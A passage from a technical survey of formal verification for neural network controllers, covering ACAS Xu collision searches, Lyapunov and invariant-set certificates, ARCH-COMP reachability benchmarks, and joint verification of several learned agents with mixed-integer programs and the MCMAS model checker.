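Limiting the intruder to low speeds did not make the system safe either. In one collision, which took 159 seconds to develop, the intruder flew at only 390.1 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder passed directly behind the guided aircraft. The angle that describes the intruder's direction then jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to the network. Bak and Tran consider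 this jump a likely cause of the collision.

Earlier researchers proved safety for HorizontalCAS, a simpler system with smaller networks and both speeds fixed, in 227 hours of processor time. At the same two speeds, Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 60.6 seconds, though on many processors at once. The earlier method is slower partly because it bounds the networks' outputs over whole regions, so its proof does not depend on rounding. It can also allow for sensor errors and pilot delay.

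### How simulation compares

Bak and Tran also simulated encounters with random directions and speeds, under the same favourable assumptions. For each type of encounter, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations. Each batch was the same size as an earlier assessment of the networks.

| | Same altitude | Vertical gap closing |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
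| Fastest guided aircraft in a simulated collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest guided aircraft in a collision from the backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

About one in 88,000 same-altitude encounters ended in a collision, always with an intruder faster than 927 feet per second. Collisions were even rarer when the vertical gap was closing, because in a randomly started encounter the gap also had to reach zero just as the aircraft met. An engineer relying on 150 million simulations of each type might have concluded that a guided aircraft was safe above 500 feet per second.

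The backward search shows only that collisions are possible, whereas simulation can estimate how often they happen. The earlier assessment simulated realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and put the probability of a collision at about one in 10,000. But because of the noise, nobody could tell whether a given collision came from the noise or from the system's advice. The collisions Bak and Tran found occur with perfect sensors and control, so the advice is at fault.

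### Why the earlier proofs still hold

None of these collisions contradicts what Reluplex proved. Property φ3, for example, requires a turn when an intruder approaches head-on, but only if the guided aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. In each of the four collisions described above, at least one aircraft flies slower than its minimum, so φ3 never applies.

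A version of φ3 for all speeds would not have been enough either, because in the tail chase the system does advise a turn, and that turn causes the collision. Whether a turn is good depends on where both aircraft go next, which depends on the system's later advice.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) applies the distinction between open-loop and closed-loop verification to networks that learn by trial and error. It calls open-loop guarantees stepwise and closed-loop guarantees multi-step. Stepwise methods are more mature, mainly because they work with standard verifiers and need no model of the environment. The survey's main table lists only three methods that give multi-step guarantees, and two of those guarantees are probabilistic.

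### One-step proofs that cover all future time

A proof about a single step can cover an unlimited number of steps if it has the right form. Let g(s) be the state one step after s, once the network has acted and the surroundings have responded. Suppose someone finds a set S that meets three conditions:

- every possible starting state lies in S,
- S contains no forbidden state, such as a collision,
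- for every s in S, g(s) also lies in S.

The third condition makes S an *invariant set*. It concerns one step, but it applies again after each step, so the system never leaves S or reaches a forbidden state. In Bak and Tran's closely related method, the states that a completed backward search never reaches form an invariant set of the rounded system, because any state that led to a collision would have been on one of the trails.

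The verification competition's cersyve benchmark contains nine control tasks of this kind, each with two to six state variables. For each task, a trained network called a safety certificate marks out the set S. The verifier must prove that S contains no forbidden states and that the system cannot leave S. As Kaulen and colleagues explain, it must check these conditions over the entire permitted range of states, whereas most of the competition's properties cover small regions around sample points.

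A *Lyapunov function* can also prove that the system settles at a target state s*, such as a drone hovering in place. It assigns a number V(s) to each state so that

V(s*) = 0, and V(s) > 0 for every other s,

V(g(s)) < V(s) for every s other than s*.

V behaves like height in a bowl with the target at the bottom, and every step takes the system lower. If V and g are continuous, a system that starts close enough to the target stays close and approaches it over time.

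The following example has one state variable s, which measures the distance from the target. Left alone, s grows by half at each step. A controller with two ReLU nodes can correct it by at most 1:

f(s) = 1 + max(0, s − 1) − max(0, s + 1),

g(s) = 1.5s + f(s).

V(s) = |s| is the distance from zero. For s between −1 and 1, f(s) = −s and this distance halves at each step. Outside that range, the correction has reached its limit.

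| s | Correction f(s) | Next state g(s) | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | falls |
| 1.8 | −1 | 1.7 | falls |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | stays the same |
| 2.2 | −1 | 2.3 | rises |

The system returns to the target from any start between −2 and 2, a range called its *region of attraction*. Testing the controller at a few small values of s would not reveal that it fails beyond 2.

### How a verifier checks a Lyapunov function

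The controller, the equations of motion and V together form one large function for the verifier to bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how α,β-CROWN can bound the drop in V, V(s) − V(g(s)), and check that it is positive. It computes these bounds as it would for a classifier, with extra linear bounds for functions such as the sine, which often appear in equations of motion. The state usually has few variables, so the verifier can also split their ranges into pieces, and a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once.

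Even if V falls at every state in a box, the system may leave the box at the next step, and V is not guaranteed to keep falling outside it. Engineers therefore use a sublevel set, defined by V(s) ≤ ρ, that fits inside the box. If V falls everywhere in this set and no step from it leaves the box, the system cannot leave the set.

Sublevel sets usually have curved edges, however, while α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input. Requiring V to fall throughout the box would often be too strict. In the example, it would fail for the box from −2.5 to 2.5, although the controller works well in the middle. Li and colleagues therefore ask the verifier to prove that, for every s in the box,

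V(s) > ρ or V(g(s)) < V(s).

With ρ = 1.8, this holds for the whole box except the target, because states beyond 1.8 satisfy the first part and the others satisfy the second. To find the largest provable region, a user can repeatedly halve the interval between a value of ρ that works and one that fails, as *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) describes.

The target needs special treatment because V cannot fall below zero there. Near the target, V falls so little at each step that even slightly loose bounds cannot prove the drop. One of Li and colleagues' code examples requires V to fall by 10% at each step, with a tolerance of one millionth. Within the proven region, this guarantees only that V eventually falls to about 0.00001, which in practice is usually as good as reaching the target.

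The verifier checks V independently, so V can come from any source, including a neural network trained alongside the controller. As with image classifiers, training can make the proof easier. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and Hsieh (2024) used the verifier's bounds when training the controller and V. On their largest system, a model of a drone, verification ran more than 11 times faster than with the best earlier method, and the proven region of attraction was 164 times as large.

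### A drone with learned physics

The competition's LSNC-ReLU benchmark uses networks trained with this method for a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Each property covers a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(s) < c₂. The ring excludes the area around the target, where proofs are hardest, so a proof for one ring does not show that the drone settles at the target. Showing that would require proofs for enough rings to cover the rest of the region, plus a separate argument for the area around the target.

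An earlier version of the benchmark, described in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), used the drone's actual equations of motion. Ladner and colleagues report that LSNC-ReLU replaces those equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The whole problem then contains only ReLU nodes, which more verifiers can handle.

The change makes the proof easier, but the proof then applies to an imitation of the drone. The world model, one of the three components that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, is now itself learned, and its accuracy is an extra assumption.

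A bound on the imitation's error could fix this. In the one-variable example, suppose the real next state can differ from g(s) by up to 0.05. For s between 1 and 1.8, V falls by at least 0.1 in the model, so it also falls in reality. Closer to the target, V falls by half of |s|, which exceeds the possible error only when |s| is above 0.1. The proof would then guarantee that |s| in the real system falls to about 0.1 or lower and stays near there, but not that the system reaches the target. The benchmark's description gives no such error bound, so success on LSNC-ReLU is evidence about the verifiers, not about a real drone.

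Marzari and colleagues similarly point out that certificates in general provide strong guarantees over long periods, but need extra modelling assumptions and still have to be verified.

### Following a system for a fixed time

When a suitable V or invariant set is hard to find, or a requirement has a deadline, such as reaching a goal within ten seconds, verifiers can instead follow the system forward for a fixed time, called the horizon. They begin with a set that contains every possible starting state. At each step, they bound the network's outputs over the current set and combine those bounds with the equations of motion to get a set that contains every possible next state. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the system is safe up to the horizon.

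Errors compound because each step starts from the previous step's overestimate. For the controller in the Lyapunov example, with s initially between −0.01 and 0.01, a crude method that treats s and the correction f(s) as unrelated multiplies the range by 2.5 at each step. After five steps it can show only that s lies between about −0.98 and 0.98. The bounds keep growing even though the system is settling down and the true range has shrunk to about ±0.0003.

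Better methods track how the correction depends on s. Linear bounds would be exact in this example, but realistic equations of motion contain sines and products, which leave some error at every step. Consistent with this, Marzari and colleagues report that the bounds get looser as the horizon gets longer.

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition without a ranking, shows how far such methods have come. Four tools took part in the 2026 category for neural network controllers: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with polynomial approximations of the motion. The category has 12 benchmarks, some with several versions, and time horizons from 0.4 to 40 seconds.

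For 10 of the 12 benchmarks, at least one tool either proved the property or found a violation in every version it could model. The table shows how long three of the tools took to find a proof on some of the tasks.

| Task | Horizon | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a braking car | 5 s | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Steering a robot round an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
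| The same, with training that makes proofs easier | 6 s | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Holding a quadrotor at a set height | 5 s | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Docking a spacecraft | 40 s | 40 | no proof | no result | no proof |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 10 s | 500 | no proof | no proof | no result |

Tools often need to split the set of starting states. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 pieces and followed each separately. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor's property only when each of the six starting ranges was a hundredth of its original width.

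The unsolved tasks show how error in the bounds accumulates. For the pole on a cart, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so error can be added at each of 500 steps. CORA succeeded when each of the four starting ranges was shortened to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. For the docking spacecraft, CORA's set of possible states "explodes over time", although simulated flights seem stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the property itself, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other craft. CORA's growing sets suggest that loose bounds also contribute.

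Details of the model can change the verification result. In one task, a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds has to bring a pendulum into a certain range within half a second. Three tools proved that it does. The fourth, immrax, can model only a controller that updates continuously, and it found that this version misses the deadline.

One benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. The guided aircraft is about 130 feet above an intruder and descending towards it, and the vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. The pilot may respond to most advisories with several different accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach checked only two of the possible combinations of choices: a pilot who always chooses the middle option and one who always chooses the worst.

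| Initial rate of descent | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved | violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, the result depends on the pilot as well as the networks. Bak and Tran remove this kind of uncertainty by assuming that the aircraft follows advice immediately and exactly. A violation here is also less serious than it sounds, because the aircraft start 25 seconds apart horizontally and still have 15 seconds to separate when the ten seconds are over.

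Progress from year to year has been modest. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) tested five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. Four of those tools returned in 2026 and settled essentially the same problems as before. JuliaReach became faster, cutting the time for one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. The controllers are also small, with at most a thousand nodes and five hidden layers, while verifiers can handle much larger networks on their own.

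Marzari and colleagues consider the lack of standard benchmarks an open problem for multi-step verification. ARCH-COMP provides shared tasks for controllers whose surroundings follow known equations, but it has no standard format for properties equivalent to VNN-LIB. The organisers still describe the properties in a plain text file, and they expect that a common format would make it easier for new tools to enter.

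## Several neural agents verified together

Two self-driving cars approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. Each has its own network, and a verifier has proved that each network commands a speed of zero whenever another car is within 30 metres. The cars come within 30 metres of each other just before the bridge, and both stop. Since neither car moves, both networks keep receiving the same inputs and commanding zero, and the cars stay stopped forever.

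Both proofs are correct, and the cars never collide, but they don't meet the joint goal that both eventually cross. The next state is t(s, f₁(s), f₂(s)), and the cars have reached a state s with t(s, 0, 0) = s. Checking either network alone can't reveal the fault, because each behaves as its specification requires. If only one car had such a network and the other drove on, both would get across.

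To find the fault, a verifier has to consider both networks together and over time. Much of the work on this problem comes from Alessio Lomuscio and colleagues at Imperial College London. Lomuscio and Maganti wrote a single network as a set of linear inequalities in 2017, and Akintunde and colleagues joined such a network to its environment in 2018. Later papers added an unpredictable environment, a second agent and memory.

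### Writing a network as inequalities

Let a be the value that enters a ReLU node and y = max(0, a) the value that leaves it. Lomuscio and Maganti describe the node with one variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ a, y ≤ a + Mδ,

y ≥ 0, y ≤ M(1 − δ).

M is a constant larger than the size of any value that can enter the node. If δ = 0, the first two inequalities give y = a, and the third then gives a ≥ 0, so the node is active. If δ = 1, the last two give y = 0, and the first then gives a ≤ 0. Together with the linear equations between layers, these inequalities describe the network exactly. If linear constraints also describe the inputs and the unwanted outputs, the result is a mixed-integer program that has a solution exactly when some permitted input produces an unwanted output.

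The choice of M affects the running time. A solver usually begins by letting δ take fractional values, which gives a relaxation. Suppose a lies between −2 and 3, and take a = 0.5, where y should also be 0.5. With M = 1,000 and δ close to one half, the inequalities allow y to reach 500.25. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, use the node's own lower and upper bounds, l and u, instead:

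y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ a − l(1 − δ).

Here δ = 1 means the node is active. With l = −2 and u = 3, the highest possible y at a = 0.5 is 1.5, which lies on the upper line that CROWN uses for the same node. If the bounds show that a cannot change sign, the node needs no δ.

To cover several time steps, the program contains a new copy of the variables for each step. The states are s₀, s₁ and so on, and the constraints require each state to follow from the one before:

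sᵢ₊₁ = t(sᵢ, f₁(sᵢ), f₂(sᵢ)).

The weights are the same in every copy, but each node needs a new binary variable δ in each copy because it may be active at one step and inactive at the next. A network with 300 ReLU nodes needs up to 300 of these variables for one decision. Two agents with such networks need up to 2 × 5 × 300 = 3,000 over five steps. If the rule t is not piecewise linear, the user also has to approximate it with a function that is.

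For the cars at the bridge, such a program could look for a starting state from which neither car has crossed after 100 steps. It would find one, but this alone would not prove that the cars wait forever.

### One network and an unpredictable pilot

The 2020 study applied this encoding to VerticalCAS, the system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five layers of 20 nodes. The intruder flies level and has no network, so the system still has only one learned agent. The new element is the pilot, who can respond to many of the advisories with any of three accelerations. After k seconds there are up to 3ᵏ possible histories, or 729 after six seconds.

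Unlike the ARCH-COMP tools, Akintunde and colleagues covered every combination of the pilot's responses. They started from the same vertical gap of about 130 feet and checked whether it was above 100 feet after each of the first six seconds. It always was when the initial descent rate was 19.5 feet per second, but at 28.5 feet per second the gap could be 100 feet or less at four of the six moments.

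At 22.5 feet per second, the program produced a run in which the system advises a climb every second and the pilot always chooses the weakest permitted acceleration. After three seconds, the vertical gap has shrunk to 97.7 feet and the guided aircraft has just begun to climb, with 22 seconds left before the two aircraft meet horizontally.

Akintunde and colleagues compared two ways of posing the problem. One puts all the histories into a single program. The other writes a separate program for each history, runs them across eight processes and stops at the first counterexample. For the six-second checks, the single program always hit the two-hour limit, while the separate programs took 9 to 13 minutes. The separate programs found each violation at 28.5 feet per second in under four seconds. Proofs take longer because the solver has to rule out every history. Each second added to the period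 checked also adds about 3,000 variables to a program, most of them continuous.

Akintunde and colleagues proved that, without a limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable whether a system with one neural agent eventually reaches a given kind of state. Their proof stores the tape of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, in two real numbers in the system's state. Each step of the system then carries out one step of the computation. A verifier that always gave the right answer could therefore decide whether any program eventually halts, which is impossible. Safety over a fixed number of steps is decidable and coNP-complete, the same complexity class as proving a property of a single network.

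### What an agent can bring about

Later the same year, in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues gave both aircraft a VerticalCAS system. Each aircraft has nine networks, each with 315 ReLU nodes in seven layers of 45. The networks issue the advisories, and each pilot then chooses between two accelerations.

When two people make choices, a verifier can check strategic claims as well as temporal ones. A temporal claim describes what happens in every run or in at least one, while a strategic claim describes what an agent or group can bring about, whatever the others do. For example, the first pilot may be able to ensure a vertical gap of more than 100 feet after k seconds, whatever the second pilot chooses. In the bridge example, the two networks never get the cars across, but if each car had a driver who could override its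 network, the drivers together would have a strategy for crossing.

Akintunde and colleagues checked such claims over one to five seconds of flight. The aircraft start less than 100 feet apart vertically and 25 seconds apart horizontally, with the first descending and the second climbing. When the climbing aircraft starts 50 or 90 feet above the other, a single program checked every claim in less than ten seconds. When it starts 10 feet above, or 30 feet below so the two must cross, checking three seconds of flight took 5 to 17 minutes, and checking four seconds was unfinished when the one-hour limit ran out. Using separate programs for the different choices was sometimes faster, but they never completed a check of more than three seconds of flight.

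Even when the answer is positive, the strategy may depend on facts that the pilot can't know, because the definition allows a pilot to act differently in two situations that look identical from the cockpit. A positive answer also covers the gap only at one moment, not during the seconds before it.

The paper also shows that these questions are PSPACE-hard in general, which means they are at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. One such problem is evaluating logical formulas of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z…", and strategic claims have a similar pattern of moves and replies. The upper bound is coNEXPTIME, which means roughly that if a claim is false, a computer that guesses the right counterexample can check it in exponential time. This bound comes from the size of the mixed-integer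 program, which can grow exponentially with the number of agents and steps.

The gap between the two bounds is wide, and Akintunde and colleagues left open whether the problem is PSPACE-complete. In an earlier study, they had proved the same two bounds for a single agent in an unpredictable environment. Verifying several agents is therefore not known to be harder in the worst case than verifying one, although it took much longer in practice.

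### Agents with memory

A car might end the wait at the bridge if its network could count how long it had been waiting. A recurrent network can do this because it passes a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. But memory alone would not guarantee success, because two identical cars that both count to ten would start at the same moment, detect each other and stop again.

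Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, extended the method to several agents with such networks. They bound the hidden state together with the state of the environment, and these bounds can get looser at every step. In one of their examples, a network receives inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and updates its memory z, which starts at 0:

new z = max(0, max(0, x₂ − x₁) − max(0, x₁ + x₂) + z).

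The first inner term is never larger than the second, so z stays at 0. Interval bounds treat the two terms separately and allow the first to be 1 while the second is 0. The upper bound on z therefore rises by 1 at every step.

Hosseini and colleagues try such bounds first because they are fast, and turn to a mixed-integer program when the bounds are too loose. The bounds still simplify that program. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the second inner node is always active and needs no binary variable. In their tests on a simulated moon lander whose network has two recurrent layers of 32 nodes, ten-step checks took 23 to 37 minutes without the bounds and 7 to 9 minutes with them.

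### Claims without a time limit

"LTL" in the paper's title stands for linear temporal logic, a language for claims such as "the pole always stays upright" or "the agent eventually reaches its target and remains there". The verification problem is undecidable, so no method works for every such claim. Hosseini and colleagues therefore combine three methods that each work for some.

- *A fixed number of steps.* If every run reaches the target within k steps, the program has proved that the target is eventually reached. If some run leaves the safe region within k steps, it has disproved that the system always stays there.
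- *A lasso.* This is a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the target. The system can then go round the same loop forever, which disproves an "eventually" claim.
- *An invariant set.* If all its states are safe, the system always stays safe. To find such a set, the program can start from the initial states and keep adding their successors until no new states appear.

The cars' run at the bridge is the shortest possible lasso, because the state never changes. If the cars have memory, their hidden states must also repeat for the run to be a lasso. A car that counts steps enters a new hidden state at each one, even when nothing on the road moves.

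The published description of the lasso search contains a mistake. The search reports a lasso when some state is reachable after two different numbers of steps, but the two visits may belong to different runs. For example, if a system starts anywhere between 0 and 1 and adds 1 at each step, one run begins at 1 and another reaches 1 after its first step, yet no run ever repeats a state. A correct search must require a single run to visit the same state twice. In the mixed-integer program, this only takes the extra equation sᵢ = sⱼ for two different steps of the same run, with equal hidden states. If the software follows the published description literally, it could produce false disproofs of "eventually" claims, but the mistake does not affect proofs based on invariant sets.

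All the experiments that cover unlimited time have one agent. In one, a network with two recurrent layers of 16 nodes balances a pole on a cart, starting with the pole upright and the cart in the middle of its track. Hosseini and colleagues proved in 5 to 12 seconds that the pole and cart stay within set limits forever. For a network with a single layer of 32 nodes, one proof took 41 seconds, but two other checks timed out after 10,000 seconds.

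They also checked whether a pendulum eventually swings close to upright. The checks took from 32 seconds to more than two hours, and 3 of the 12 did not finish. In both tasks they replaced the nonlinear equations of motion with piecewise linear approximations, so the results apply to the real equations only as far as the approximations are accurate.

The claims about several agents again have a time limit. Hosseini and colleagues studied two or four agents moving on a plane with one landmark per agent. Each agent can start anywhere in a square, and its network has two recurrent layers of 8 nodes. The researchers asked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to one. Each claim nests two time limits of up to nine steps, so it can cover up to 18 steps. The running time grew almost exponentially with the limit.

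They report that one of these two claims is true and the other false, but the labels are probably swapped. As printed, the results would mean that the agent reaches a landmark and stays there but does not keep coming back to one, which is impossible because an agent that stays at a landmark is at one at every later step.

### Ten agents, two at a time

Methods that follow a system forward have particular trouble with agents that avoid collisions well. Suppose an agent passes an obstacle on the left or right, depending on exactly where it starts. A single convex region that contains both paths also contains the obstacle, so a method that uses such a region can't prove that the agent misses the obstacle.

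Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024), in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, work backwards from collisions instead, as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu, and track only the position of one agent relative to the other. Their method has four steps:

1. The user defines a set C of relative positions that count as collisions.
2. A mixed-integer program that contains both networks considers every relative position from which the agents would be in C one step later. It finds how far these positions extend in a given direction.
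3. The method repeats this for several directions. The results enclose a convex region that contains all such positions.
4. If this region lies entirely inside C, a pair can be in collision at the next step only if it is in collision already. A pair that starts apart therefore stays apart forever.

The positions outside C then form an invariant set. If part of the region lies outside C, the agents may still be safe from many positions. They can check their current position during operation by solving a small linear program in less than two milliseconds per pair.

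The main computation took 11 seconds for two agents with networks trained to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, a hand-written rule for avoiding collisions. Dong and colleagues also tested groups of up to ten agents, whose networks had two hidden layers of 20 nodes. Each pair took 200 to 320 seconds. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so the whole group would take 2.5 to 4 hours if the pairs were handled one at a time, and less if several were handled at once. The method requires the agents to move according to known linear equations and allows for sensor errors up to a stated size.

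Checking every pair of agents is enough to rule out collisions, because every collision involves two agents, but it doesn't prove that the agents will make progress. Suppose four cars reach a crossroads from four directions and each gives way to any car on its right. Any two or three of them would get across, but all four would wait forever.

Dong and colleagues prove only that agents do not collide, so the cars at the bridge would satisfy their property. Even agents that never move would pass the test immediately, since the only positions that lead to a collision are those already in C.

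### Estimates instead of proofs

A recurrent network can respond to the same observation in different ways, depending on its memory. A verifier that allows every combination of numbers in the hidden state will find errors that could never occur, because no actual history produces that memory. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) estimates how many of the memories that can occur lead to a wrong action.

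One method records the network's hidden states during training and uses them to train a second network to predict whether a given hidden state could occur in a given situation. It then draws hidden states at random, keeps those that the second network accepts, and counts how many lead to the wrong action. A standard statistical bound gives the margin of error. In one example, a margin of five percentage points with 99.9% confidence requires about 10,400 accepted states and about as many examples to test the second network.

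For a single agent navigating a 4 by 4 grid, 23.9% of random memories led to a collision, compared with 1.4% of those accepted by the filter. A method that computes the share without sampling also gave 1.4%, but it took more than three minutes, while the sampling estimate took 0.03 seconds. On a 16 by 16 grid, the slower method did not finish within 45 minutes.

In the experiment with several agents, two robots must push a large box together. Marzari and Marchesini asked whether each robot chooses to push when it stands in front of the box. The networks use recurrent layers of 16 or 32 nodes. The overall result is the worse robot's result.

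| Grid | Size of recurrent layer | Memories leading to the wrong action | Margin of error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 16 | 1.18% | 1.76 points | 18 milliseconds |
| 20 by 20 | 32 | 1.73% | 2.12 points | 48 milliseconds |

The stated confidence is 99%. In both cases the margin is larger than the estimate, so the results are compatible with no errors and with error rates of around 3% or 4%. The margin also depends on the second network being about as accurate on random memories as on the examples used to test it.

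The method is fast partly because it ignores how the robots interact and examines each one separately, in one situation and for one decision. Two robots that always push when they are in front of the box may still never arrive there together, much as the two cars never cross the bridge.

### What the methods assume about the other agents

The table compares the experiments. Node counts are for a single network, and "known" means that the verifier has the exact weights.

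| Study | Learned agents | ReLU or recurrent nodes | Horizon | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues, one VerticalCAS system | 1 | 100 | 6 steps | Intruder flies level |
| Akintunde and colleagues, two VerticalCAS systems | 2 | 315 | Up to 5 steps | Networks known; each pilot has two choices |
| Hosseini and colleagues, pole and pendulum | 1 | 10 to 32 | Unlimited | None |
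| Hosseini and colleagues, landmarks | 2 or 4 | 16 | Nested limits of up to 9 steps | Networks known |
| Dong and colleagues | Up to 10 | 40 | Unlimited, if the test succeeds | Networks known; checked in pairs |
| Marzari and Marchesini, box pushing | 2 | 16 or 32 recurrent | One decision | Not modelled; each agent checked separately |

The joint proofs all require the exact weights of every learned agent. This is realistic for a fleet of robots from one manufacturer, but competing carmakers may not share their networks. If one manufacturer retrains its network, the joint proof no longer applies, even if the new network still has every property proved about the old one alone.

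One alternative is to assume that the other agent may do anything physically possible. Dong and colleagues define the set of positions from which some permitted commands, by either agent, would lead to a collision at the next step. This set doesn't depend on the networks, so a proof based on it would hold for any controller. But the set is usually far too large to prove anything useful. Two cars in neighbouring lanes would count as unsafe, because one could swerve into the other.

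A rule that limits what the other agent may do, such as "stay in your lane", makes the set smaller. But the rule must be strong enough for the joint goal. "Stop when another car is near" is easy to prove for each car and prevents collisions, but it causes the deadlock at the bridge. "The car from the north goes first" would resolve the deadlock if both networks follow the rule.

The number of agents must also be fixed in advance, because the programs need variables for each agent or a separate check for each pair. Proofs for groups of any size exist, but they use much simpler descriptions of the agents.

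## Whole multi-agent designs verified with the learned parts simplified

Joint proofs that keep every weight of every network have covered at most ten agents. To cover dozens of agents, or any number of them, researchers start from a design in which each agent has a few possible states and fixed rules for moving between them. To fit a neural network into such a design, they must first replace it with something simpler.

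### Agents as finite state machines

The standard technique for such designs is model checking. It explores every possible run of a discrete model and either confirms a claim or produces a run that violates it (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*).

*MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) is a model checker for multi-agent systems. The user gives each agent private local states, actions that the other agents can observe, and a protocol listing the actions allowed in each local state. Another rule determines the agent's next local state from its current one and all agents' actions. The environment is modelled as another agent.

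In one of their examples, a sender must deliver a single bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver. The channel may lose messages in either direction but never alters them. The sender repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives. The receiver waits for the bit and then keeps sending acknowledgements.

The sender has four local states (the bit is 0 or 1, and the acknowledgement has arrived or not) and the receiver has three (nothing yet, 0 or 1). Only 6 of the 12 combinations can occur, three for each value of the bit: the receiver has nothing, the receiver has the bit but the sender has no acknowledgement, or the acknowledgement has arrived.

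MCMAS can check claims about knowledge as well as time. In this logic, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every reachable state that looks the same to that agent. Lomuscio and colleagues check two claims about the moment when the bit is 0 and the acknowledgement has arrived:

- *The sender knows that the receiver knows the bit is 0.* This is true. The sender's local state occurs only when the receiver holds 0, and the receiver holds 0 only when the bit is 0.
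- *It is common knowledge that the bit is 0*, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. This is false. The receiver cannot tell whether its acknowledgement arrived. If it did not, the sender cannot tell whether the receiver has the bit. If the receiver has nothing, it cannot tell 0 from 1. Three such steps lead to a state in which the bit is 1.

A claim that the bit eventually arrives would also fail, because the channel in the model can lose every message. The user can rule this out with a fairness condition, here that the channel works in both directions infinitely often, but the proof then depends on that condition.

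MCMAS can also check whether an agent has a strategy that achieves a goal. In another example, a general races three horses against a king's three. Each of the king's horses is faster than the general's horse of the same class, and the king runs his fastest first. MCMAS confirms that the general can win two of the three races and outputs the strategy, which is to lose the first race with his slowest horse. An optional setting requires an agent to act the same way in situations it can't tell apart. This excludes strategies that rely on facts the agent can't observe. The definition used for the two VerticalCAS pilots allowed such strategies.

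The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. MCMAS stores sets of states as compressed logical formulas, which often makes large designs practical to check. In one test, MCMAS took 14 seconds to check a protocol that lets 60 diners find out whether one of them paid the bill without learning who.

### From two robots to any number

Compression allows more agents to be checked, but checking 60 agents proves nothing about 61. Some designs avoid this limit because they have a cutoff, a number c such that a claim true for c agents is true for every larger number.

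Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that for one class of designs the cutoff is the number of agents the claim mentions. In their example, each robot moves along its own track one position at a time and has a sensor that may be wrong by one position. A robot halts when its sensor reads 3 or more, and the goal zone covers positions 2 to 4. The claim is that a halted robot knows that any other robot is in the goal zone.

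This claim refers to two robots, so checking it with two is enough. The two-robot model has 201 states, and the check took less than a tenth of a second. Checking larger groups directly took 18 seconds for 30 robots (about 10²⁷ states) and 868 seconds for 60. For 90 robots, the program had not finished building the model after an hour.

The proof shows that two robots, as far as the claim can tell, behave the same alone as in a group of any size n:

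1. Take any run of the large group and delete the other robots' individual actions. What remains is a possible run of the two alone.
2. Take any run of the two alone and add n − 2 robots that copy the first one. Whenever it acts, they repeat the action one after another. They are then always in the same local state as the first robot, so they can join any action that all robots must perform together.

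The copying adds steps during which the two original robots do not change, so the claim must not refer to the exact next step. A claim that did could be used to count the robots, because a larger group needs more turns before each joint action.

### What a cutoff assumes about the agents

The theorem requires identical agents with finitely many local states. An agent may act alone or take part in an action that all agents perform at once, and its next state depends only on its own action. A car that stops because one particular car is near does not fit this description, so the theorem does not cover the two cars at the bridge.

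Kouvaros and Lomuscio also allow every agent to do nothing at any step. This means a run in which nothing ever happens is always possible, so a claim that the system eventually reaches some goal is false unless the goal holds from the start. The theorem is useful for claims that something bad never happens, but it cannot show that the system makes progress.

These restrictions exclude designs for which checking only a few agents would be misleading. Suppose a depot has ten charging points, and the claim is that an arriving robot always finds a free one. The claim mentions only one robot and holds for up to ten, but it fails for eleven. The theorem does not apply to this design because one robot's action can block another's.

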